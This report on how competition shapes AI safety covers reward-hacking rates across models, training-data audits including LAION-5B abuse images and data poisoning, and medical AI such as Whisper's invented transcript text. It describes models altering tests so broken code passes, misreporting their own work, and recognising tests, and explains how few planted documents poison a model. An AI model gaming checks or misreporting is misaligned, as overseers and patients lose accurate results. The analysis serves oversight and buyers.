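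In a hospital, a model might fail to open a scan report and not mention this in the discharge letter. The letter would look complete, so the doctor would have no reason to search for the missing result. OpenAI's disclosure in the system card, which the patient will probably never see, helps if the hospital or its supplier reads it and adds a check.

GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have trouble reporting honestly on their own work. OpenAI may have had good reasons to reject one and release the other, such as a lower rate of misreporting in the released model or a workable remedy. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests to check this, but Jain gave no figures when explaining the September decision. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with reporting the jailbreak problem plainly. But he expects tests to become more misleading and models to become harder to control, so he reads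 unchanged scores as a sign that developers are falling behind.

### How much cheating buyers accept

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of safety tests that lets buyers compare developers. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it. For example, a coding agent might alter a test so that broken code passes. The rates below come from 25 scenarios that iAfrica and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* both reported. The last column assumes an agent that has 250 similar chances to cheat in a working week.

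| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Expected cheats per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 10 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 157 |

Even the lowest cheating rate leaves some work for the buyer. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as writing that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. Gray Swan also argued that a habit of cheating on small tasks points to larger problems when more is at stake.

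The market evidently does not force every developer to fix this defect before release. This doesn't show that buyers knowingly accept the defect, since few could have compared these rates before December. Some may also use a model only for work that they check anyway. Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", and sales over the next year would be a fair test of that. If customers keep buying models that cheat half the time when a better one costs about the same, a lack of information about the rates will no longer be a good explanation.

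Cheating is also a defect that developers have a commercial reason to fix, because the fake result usually goes to the paying customer. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, while Google and xAI, which have the same reason to fix it, had much worse results with these models. The incentive alone therefore does not determine how much a developer repairs. Google's newer Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting prompt injection, so a buyer should look at the test closest to its own use rather than at a developer's overall reputation.

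GPT-6.2 Astra had the winning score, but it often recognises tests, so it may cheat more in real work than it did here. Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among its clients and notes that Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. The client ties can't explain the ranking, because the developers with the worst results in the table are clients too. Kolter's board seat is a better reason for another group to repeat the test, which Gray Swan has made easier by publishing its results.

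### Whether competition speeds up repairs

Competition may lead firms both to release products early and to repair them faster. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied security flaws shared by several software vendors. The number of affected vendors varied from flaw to flaw, so the researchers could compare how long vendors took to release a patch when more or fewer others had the same problem.

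Arora and colleagues found support for two effects that other vendors have on how quickly a vendor patches a flaw. The direct effect comes from rivals in the same market, since customers can switch to whichever product is repaired first. The indirect effect comes from vendors in other markets whose products share the flaw. One plausible reason is that the first vendor's patch alerts attackers to the flaw, which puts everyone else's customers in more danger.

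This fits the 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, so firms can patch faster and still rush releases. Whether users are better off depends on how much harm the defect does before the patch arrives and whether anyone can reverse that harm.

By contrast, Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, found that web browser vendors between 2009 and 2018 generally patched security flaws faster when fewer firms held most of the market. Browsers are free to users and earn money from advertising. Free chatbots may resemble them more than they resemble the software that businesses pay for.

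Both studies concern security flaws, which a vendor can usually define precisely and then confirm are fixed. A jailbreak that works on several developers' models is a similar kind of flaw. Once it is public, each developer has a reason to block it before its rivals do. If a model gives slightly worse advice to anxious people, there is no shared, public flaw for rivals to fix first, and customers who don't notice the problem will not switch to another model.

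## Checking the training data

Some defects are already in the training data before there is a model to test. A developer that finds one at that stage can delete the material. If it finds the defect later, it has to pay for training again or put a filter around the finished model. A careful developer would therefore make these checks early, in roughly this order:

| Check | Main cost | What it can miss |
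|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Tracing owners, then paying for some material or giving it up | Works that someone copied onto another site |
| Illegal and private material | Comparing every file with lists of known material | Images on no list, private details in ordinary prose |
| Errors and missing groups | Experts' time and new data | Mistakes that look plausible |
| Deliberate tampering | Searching for a few documents among billions | Text that looks harmless by itself |
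| Overlap with test questions | Comparing the data with every test | Reworded or translated questions |

### Where the data came from

The developer needs to know who made the material and whether it is allowed to use that material. This is difficult for text from the web, where a page may carry a licence from someone who never owned the text. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, cites audits that found licensing hard to establish at the scale of training data. Developers also train on text generated by other models, so a full check would have to cover those models' training data too.

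Good records of where the training data came from make later checks easier. If one website turns out to be full of false medical advice, a developer that knows which documents came from it can remove them all at once.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images, published by the non-profit organisation LAION for training AI models. It was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI, the company behind that model, helped pay for the dataset's development. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse.

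Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory could not legally view suspected child abuse images, so it compared digital fingerprints of the files with those of known abuse images. A Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023) reports that the team found more than 3,200 suspected images, of which its partners confirmed over 1,000. The team examined only part of the dataset, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) noted, so the true number is probably higher.

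The suspected images amount to about one in 1.8 million. By the 3/p rule, someone would have to look at more than 5 million random images to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Comparing fingerprints is far more efficient, but it can find only images already on a list.

Thiel said in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the work was slow and methodical, but it took only from about September to December. LAION could have asked a child-protection group for a similar comparison before it published the list, as Thiel's report recommends for future datasets. LAION had tried to remove illegal material itself but warned that there was "no guarantee" it had found everything.

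LAION took the dataset down after the report and later republished it with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* described. The new version does not affect copies already downloaded or models already trained. Stability AI said it had filtered the data before training and also blocks unsafe prompts and images. Outsiders cannot tell from LAION's list of links how much Stability AI's filter caught.

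Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel traced the problem to competition, which had led to many AI projects being "effectively rushed to market". However, his study measured what was in the dataset, not how companies set their schedules. LAION is also a non-profit with no sales to lose. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) offered a simpler explanation, that companies find it cheaper to deal with such material after someone else has identified it. In the meantime, the victims are harmed, and some of them appear in the data many times.

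Private information is harder to find than known illegal images. Software can search for phone and identity numbers, but it may miss a forum post that describes a neighbour's illness. No central list of such posts exists, and the neighbour may never learn that a developer used the post.

### Errors and missing groups

Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues titled their 2021 study of AI in high-stakes fields "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", which is one reason data errors last. They described "data cascades", in which an organisation undervalues data work and the model later fails as a result. The study came out before ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about habits in the field than about today's developers. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* extends the concern to newer kinds of data, including labels and text that models produce.

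An error can survive for years even in a small, public dataset. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) reports a long-standing mistake in the documentation of the UCI Heart Disease data, which researchers use to compare programs that predict heart disease. The mistake concerns typical angina, a form of chest pain. Software that checks patient records for gaps or impossible values would not detect an error in the documentation. Researchers were still publishing comparisons based on part of this data in 2026. Far fewer people would be looking for a similar mistake in a developer's private data.

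Groups missing from the training data are easy to overlook because they may barely affect the average error rate. Suppose a model writes discharge letters for a hospital where 2 per cent of patients speak a language that the training data barely covers. The model makes an error in 10 per cent of those patients' letters and in 1 per cent of everyone else's. The overall error rate is 1.18 per cent, so a developer that looks only at that figure will hardly notice the problem.

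Fixing the training data for a language means collecting new text from its speakers, who may bring in too little revenue to cover the cost. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for the language anyway, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

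### Deliberate tampering

An attacker can also make a model misbehave by planting documents in its training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

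Souly and colleagues found that the number of tampered documents needed for an attack to succeed stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. If an attack required a fixed percentage of the data, the largest dataset would have needed about 43 times as many tampered documents as the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern when they tampered with fine-tuning data.

A bigger dataset therefore offers little protection, and it makes the tampering harder to find. Suppose 1,000 tampered documents were enough. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 documents picked at random from a dataset of 100 million to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a tampered one, and about 13 million from a dataset 43 times larger. They would also have to recognise that the document had been tampered with.

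The researchers planted the documents themselves, so the experiments show that the attack is feasible but not how often anyone attempts it. The largest model was also small by the standards of leading developers. The trend still matters for those developers, because a defence that relied on the amount of clean data would have become relatively weaker with every new model.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study in breast cancer, notes that researchers often build medical models on a shared model that someone else trained, largely on public text. A hospital that adapts such a model to its own records inherits any tampering in the original training data and can't detect it by checking those records.

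Researchers at Anthropic found in 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave, so screening the data is not enough on its own either.

### Overlap with the test questions

If test questions appear in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score will then overstate what it can do. Suppose a model can answer 70 per cent of new medical questions. A fifth of the questions in a benchmark were in its training data, and it gets 95 per cent of those right. Its score will be 75 per cent, and a hospital might choose it over a better model that scored 73 per cent with none of the questions in its training data.

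Safety tests have the same problem. A model trained on the harmful requests in a test may have learned to refuse those particular requests, and could still comply with a new one.

Developers can search the training data for the text of each test and delete what they find. This uses computing time and removes little useful data, so it is probably the cheapest of the five checks. But it also lowers the score the developer can advertise. The developer needs to know the model's real ability for its own decisions, so it has a reason to measure the overlap but little reason to publish the result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

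### Why the incentive is weaker than for testing

Buyers won't pay extra for care they can't see, and they see even less of a model's training data than of its testing. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that companies buying an AI tool often cannot find out even what kind of content the model learned from. Firms may still profit from cleaning their data if the improvement shows up in test scores.

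Faults in the data can also take years to appear, as the heart-disease error did, and they are harder to trace than faults in testing. A patient who received the wrong dose can use the letter as evidence, but to blame the training data, the patient's lawyer would have to find the documents that led to the error among billions that the developer keeps private.

Openness about training data also carries a financial risk. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic. If publishing a list of sources raised the chance of a similar settlement by one percentage point, the list would cost a developer $15 million on average. A developer that keeps careful records of its data sources also has more to hand over in court than one that keeps none.

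Racing seems to have made developers less open about their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, write that developers disclosed more until the race led them to hold back for competitive advantage and to avoid liability. In *How to train your GPAI model*, lawyers at the firm Slaughter and May also describe growing reluctance to disclose as the race intensified. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives, because a developer protecting a trade secret and one hiding its use of pirated books would both decline to answer.

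Developers still have some incentives to check their data. Removing duplicates and badly written text improves a model, so they have a commercial reason to do it. They also have a legal reason to look for child sexual abuse images, because possessing them is a crime. Developers are most likely to neglect checks for faults that neither lower a test score nor break a clear law, such as having too little text in a language with few speakers.

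### How much developers disclose

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring, since 55 of the indicators were new. But companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 30 per cent agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before.

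Companies scored lowest on the 34 points for what goes into a model. Twenty of these concern data, and most of the rest concern computing power and methods.

| Company | Points out of 34 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 34 |
| Average of all 13 | 9.2 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3 or fewer each |
| Midjourney and Mistral | 0 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many of these points as the other nine. Business customers may be asking for the information, which would suggest that buyers can improve disclosure by insisting on it. But one company refused to take part, saying this kind of transparency was unsuitable for firms that serve businesses. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. A high score shows only that a company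 described its data, which could still be full of errors.

Even when a firm releases a model's weights, outsiders may still be unable to check its training data. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### The EU's training-data summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

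| Subject | What the summary reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Names of the smaller ones |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains, and individual works |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else | Who licensed it and what it contains |
| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which products | How much |
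| Output of other models | Names of the models, if they are on the market | How much |
| Size | One of three broad ranges | The exact size and mix |
| Illegal content | A general description of how the developer removed it | How much it found |

The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The smallest and largest datasets in the tampering experiments would both fall within it.

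The Commission designed the summary mainly to help people, especially copyright holders, enforce their rights while protecting developers' trade secrets. A safety reviewer will learn less from it because the form has no field for factual errors, tampering checks or overlap with tests. A hospital would have to ask the developer about those directly.

Many developers were slow to publish even these summaries. The duty to publish them has applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it until August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in a January 2026 search. It found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five against 242 criteria.

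Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33 and 25 per cent. Its answer to a question about the use of public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document as its EU summary, so the company may not have meant it as one. If small teams could complete the form well, the burden of the paperwork is a poor explanation for the largest firms' silence.

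In late August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle its copyright case. A developer that expects openness to bring a claim as large as that settlement might prefer the fine. But in serious cases the AI Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, which could cost the developer much more.

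## Putting a model to work in a hospital

Foundation models reach patients in four main ways. They draft notes from recordings of appointments, suggest diagnoses or treatments to clinicians, sort patients by urgency (triage) and answer patients' questions.

Hospitals also use a lot of older AI, such as software that looks for tumours in mammograms or scores a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Each tool does one task and was trained on data for that task. Some of the best evidence on medical AI is about these tools. It shows how well hospitals and regulators handle testing, but not how often a foundation model makes mistakes.

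### What medical regulators examine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Whether a product counts as a device depends largely on its intended use. A developer can sell a general model without FDA clearance, even if a medical product later relies on that model.

Software for clinicians falls outside the FDA's device rules if it meets four conditions, which the agency explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, support the clinician's judgement without replacing it, and let the clinician check the basis for each recommendation.

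| Use of the software | FDA review before sale |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes or discharge papers for a clinician to check | Usually none |
| Suggesting treatments to a clinician and explaining why | None if it meets all four conditions |
| Analysing scans or guiding urgent decisions | Generally required |
| Advising patients directly | The software counts as a device, but the FDA does not enforce its rules for some lower-risk tools |

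A small change to a product can determine whether the FDA enforces its device rules. The agency does not intend to enforce them for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the rules apply. A clinician making an urgent decision may have no time to question the prediction, and people in a hurry rely more on automated advice.

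The FDA lists discharge papers as an example of work that can fall outside device review. The discharge-letter software described earlier could therefore reach patients without a medical regulator examining either the product or its underlying model. That is reasonable only if doctors actually check the drafts.

In the European Union, too, the manufacturer's stated purpose determines whether software is a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treats AI in such devices as high-risk. A chatbot sold for general use falls outside the device rules, even if people ask it about chest pain.

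The FDA is considering how to handle generative AI, which produces new text or images. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 and had received hundreds of comments by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The discussion paper, which is not policy, raises the problem that many medical products rely on another company's foundation model. *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) explains that the product's maker may know little about that model's design or training data, which makes errors hard to trace. The supplier may also update the model after the product goes on sale.

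The FDA suggests two stages of testing, starting with benchmarks of medical knowledge and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for example by running the product silently alongside normal care. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would bring useful products to patients sooner, but it depends on the monitoring being done, and Williams and Scurrell noted that most registered AI health tools have no plan for it.

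### Invented text in medical notes

Whisper, OpenAI's foundation model for speech recognition, shows how a known defect can reach hospitals. It usually transcribes speech well but sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. They used 13,140 short clips of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the clips through Whisper twice in spring 2023. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they compared the two transcripts and checked suspicious differences by hand.

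Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. About 38 per cent of those transcripts contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up health condition. The rate of invented text was 1.7 per cent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent for the others, and long pauses seemed to make it worse. The true rates may be higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

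Whisper had improved by December 2023, when it invented text on only 12 of the 187 clips. Some of that drop may be luck, since the researchers had picked clips that failed earlier and the failures were partly random. Five other companies' services invented nothing on the same clips. Testing on clips that Whisper had got wrong favours its rivals, but the result still suggests that the defect was avoidable.

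The 1.4 per cent rate comes from clips that lasted about ten seconds on average, and a 15-minute appointment contains 90 stretches of that length. If each carried the same independent risk, 72 per cent of appointments would have at least one invented passage. If the risk had fallen as far as the December retest suggested, the figure would be about 8 per cent. Nobody has measured either figure in real appointments, where the sound, speakers and software differ.

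OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". But by October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a note-taking tool that the company Nabla had built on it, according to *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical language, and its tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Schellmann also co-wrote the Whisper study, so the article does not independently check that study's findings.

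Nabla said it knew about the defect and was working to reduce its effects. Doctors had to edit and approve each note. But the tool deleted the original recording, for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so a doctor who doubted a sentence could not check it against the audio. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* reports that the company also used doctors' edits to measure errors. This method can't count the errors that doctors miss, which are the most dangerous. If doctors became less careful, they would make fewer edits and the tool would appear to improve.

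OpenAI gave up little by issuing the warning, and people could still download Whisper and use it however they liked. The defect has also spread. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that other developers have trained speech models on Whisper's transcripts. In a 2025 test cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), one of the larger Whisper models produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech. That figure does not apply to ordinary conversation, but medical appointments include silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

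### Who does the testing

At least four parties could catch an error like this, and each has a reason to rely on the others.

| Party | What it can test | Why it may leave the testing to others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The general model | It has warned against medical use |
| Software company | The finished product | It assumes the developer tested the model, and doctors approve the output |
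| Hospital | The product with its own patients and staff | The product is on an approved list |
| Clinician | Each note or recommendation | The hospital chose the product |

A place on a government's approved list doesn't guarantee that an AI tool is accurate. Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 companies to sell AI note-taking tools (often called AI scribes). It tested all the bidders' tools on the same two simulated appointments, and medical professionals reviewed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that every approved product made at least one kind of error. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

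Accuracy counted for 4 per cent of the score, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30 per cent. A bidder could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. The average approved company earned 12 of the 20 points for accuracy, so perfect notes would have gained it only 8 more points out of a possible 530. Bidders therefore had little reason to spend money on more accurate notes.

The companies also produced their notes without the evaluators watching. They attested that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to show that wrong drug names were common.

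Will Falk, a health-care consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit covered tools from 2024 and that newer ones are better. He added that every serious user expects clinicians to review the notes. Ontario advised doctors to review the notes but did not require the software to make doctors confirm that they had.

A more recent comparison also supports careful review. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former US military personnel, compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians on five standard cases. Thirty raters who did not know who wrote each note scored the clinicians' notes higher (EMJ, *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, 2026). The researchers recommended using the tools only for drafts (RT Magazine, 2026). However, five cases cover little of medicine, and clinicians in a study may write better notes than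 they would at the end of a long shift.

Doctors catch a smaller share of a tool's errors as those errors become rarer. Suppose a tool makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 notes and doctors catch 90 per cent of them, so 10 reach patients. A better tool makes only 20, but doctors come to trust it and catch half, so 10 still reach patients. A hospital therefore needs to measure how well the doctors and the tool work together.

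#### How many hospitals test locally

Most US hospitals say they check at least some of their older, predictive AI. In a 2024 survey analysed by ONC, the federal health IT office, 82 per cent of the hospitals using such models said they had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of them, and 71 per cent had done so for all or most. The figures for bias were 74 and 57 per cent. About half of the hospitals responded, and they were reporting on their own work, so the real rates could be lower.

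A study of 2023 data found that 61 per cent of hospitals using predictive models had tested their accuracy on the hospital's own patient data, and 44 per cent had tested for bias, according to MedTech Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that used models from their records supplier. Hospitals that buy models may assume that the supplier has tested them. Hospitals that build their own also tend to have more money and staff, which is another possible explanation.

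In the 2024 survey, 74 per cent of hospitals said that several groups were accountable for evaluating their predictive AI. Sharing accountability can bring in more expertise, but it also makes it easier for each group to assume that another has done the evaluation.

The survey's testing figures do not cover generative AI, which 31.5 per cent of hospitals already used in their records systems in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Generative AI is harder to test because someone has to read each generated note, whereas a hospital can compare thousands of risk scores with what happened to the patients.

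### Chatbots that advise patients

No clinician checks a chatbot's answer before a patient at home acts on it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai researchers published the first independent safety evaluation of it the next month, according to the hospital system's announcement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

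Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 medical cases, presented each to ChatGPT Health in 16 variations, and compared its 960 answers with the urgency levels that three doctors had chosen. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65 per cent of non-urgent cases. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*).

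The test used written cases, so no patient stayed at home because of the advice. The 960 answers also came from only 60 medical problems, so the percentages are less precise than they look. Even so, OpenAI could have run a test of this size before the launch.

A good result on written cases can also mislead. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people were given ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned to use either a chatbot or any source they liked. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than the comparison group. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but testing the models alone would not have revealed this problem.

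### Recalls of AI devices

Studies of recalls cover products that the FDA has reviewed, most of which use older, specialised AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by late 2024. Nearly all had come through the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its device is similar to one already on sale but does not require a prospective trial on people.

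The makers had recalled 60 of the devices, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Problems with diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as the type of maker and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published evidence from tests on patients or their data.

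We would expect early recalls if makers sold devices before testing them enough. But the first-year figure counts recalls, not devices, and a few devices had many recalls. Only about 3 per cent of the devices had a recall in their first year. Makers may also have tested devices without reporting the tests. According to Healthcare Brew (2025), the US health department said it could not confirm the study's numbers. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found a similar link between missing clinical evidence and recalls among 903 devices. Many of these devices were probably also in the first study, so the second is only partly independent support.

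Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, and say the idea needs further study. Another possibility is that publicly traded companies sell more units, so more users find the faults. The study has no data on how long companies spent testing.

#### From an error to an injury

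Koenecke and colleagues counted invented sentences, Ramaswamy's team counted wrong advice in written cases, and Lee and colleagues counted recalls. None of them counted injured patients. A recall may prevent injuries if the maker acts early.

Hospitals often lack the records to link an error to an injury. Once a tool has deleted the recording of an appointment, an invented symptom looks like one the patient described. The lack of proven injuries is therefore weak evidence that these tools are safe.

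### What a rigorous trial takes

The best evidence on medical AI comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which used specialised software rather than a foundation model. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either screening by radiologists with AI support or the usual reading by two radiologists.

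Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent in the other group, without raising more false alarms. Earlier results had shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The trial tested the whole screening process, including the people, so a hospital can learn far more from it than from the software's score on old images.

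The most important question was whether screening with AI would miss dangerous cancers. To find out, the researchers spent about two more years tracking cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such cancers affected fewer than 2 in 1,000 women, so the gap was only about 11 women. A trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a drop of that size.

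The trial began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. No developer of foundation models could wait five years for each release, and the model would be obsolete by the end. A more practical approach is to run a large trial of a way of working with a model, then use shorter tests to check that each new model performs at least as well as the one in the trial. This requires the supplier to tell the hospital whenever the model changes.

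### The cost of waiting

Testing can also harm patients by keeping a useful tool from them. The Swedish trial suggests that women who had the usual screening missed out on earlier diagnoses.

Foundation models may offer larger gains. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

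Those are large differences, and a hospital should not dismiss them just because the company that built the system ran the study. But a simulated patient does not leave out a symptom from embarrassment or get worse while waiting for a scan. The study also compared the system with doctors, whereas a hospital would probably have doctors use it, and the experiment by Bean and colleagues showed that users do not always get the information a model could give them.

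Suppose a hospital thinks there is a four in five chance that such a system would work well there. If it works well, doctors make 10 more correct diagnoses a month, but if it doesn't, it leads them to make 20 more wrong ones. A three-month test would show whether it works well.

| | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses lost by testing for three months | 24 |
| Wrong diagnoses if the hospital starts now and notices a problem after a year | 48 |
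| Wrong diagnoses if the hospital starts now and notices a problem after three months | 12 |

If a missed benefit and a wrong diagnosis count equally, the hospital should test the model first when it would take a year to notice the problem. If it monitors closely enough to notice within three months, it should start using the model now. Good monitoring can therefore justify a shorter test, but only if it is already in place.

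### What a hospital should ask for before use

The hospital should put these requests to the software company, which may need to pass some of them on to the developer.

| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| The name and version of the underlying model, and any warnings from its developer | The developer may have advised against medical use |
| A written list of who tested what, on which version | It exposes tests that each party left to another |
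| Results from patients like the hospital's own, including those with strong accents or speech problems | A good average can hide a high error rate in one group |
| A live demonstration on cases that the hospital chooses | The company cannot pick its best result |
| A minimum score for accuracy | Strengths elsewhere should not make up for wrong drug names |
| Access to recordings or source documents until a clinician has approved the note | Staff need something to check it against |
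| Notice before the model changes, and the right to delay the change | Earlier tests may not apply to the new model |
| A way to report errors and switch the tool off | Monitoring only helps if someone can act on it |

The hospital should then run the tool in the background, so that staff can compare its output with normal care before anyone relies on it. A few clinicians would then use it in a live trial, to see how many of its errors they catch. Staff can also measure this without risk to patients by planting known mistakes in practice drafts.

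The silent run has to be large enough to find rare errors. By the 3/p rule, staff would have to check about 3,000 discharge letters and find no dangerous errors to be 95 per cent confident that their rate is below 1 in 1,000. At six minutes a letter, that is 300 hours of work. Ten hospitals that use the same version could each check 300 letters and share the results, which would cut the work to 30 hours each. Each hospital would still need a smaller check of its own, because its patients, records and staff may differ from the others'.

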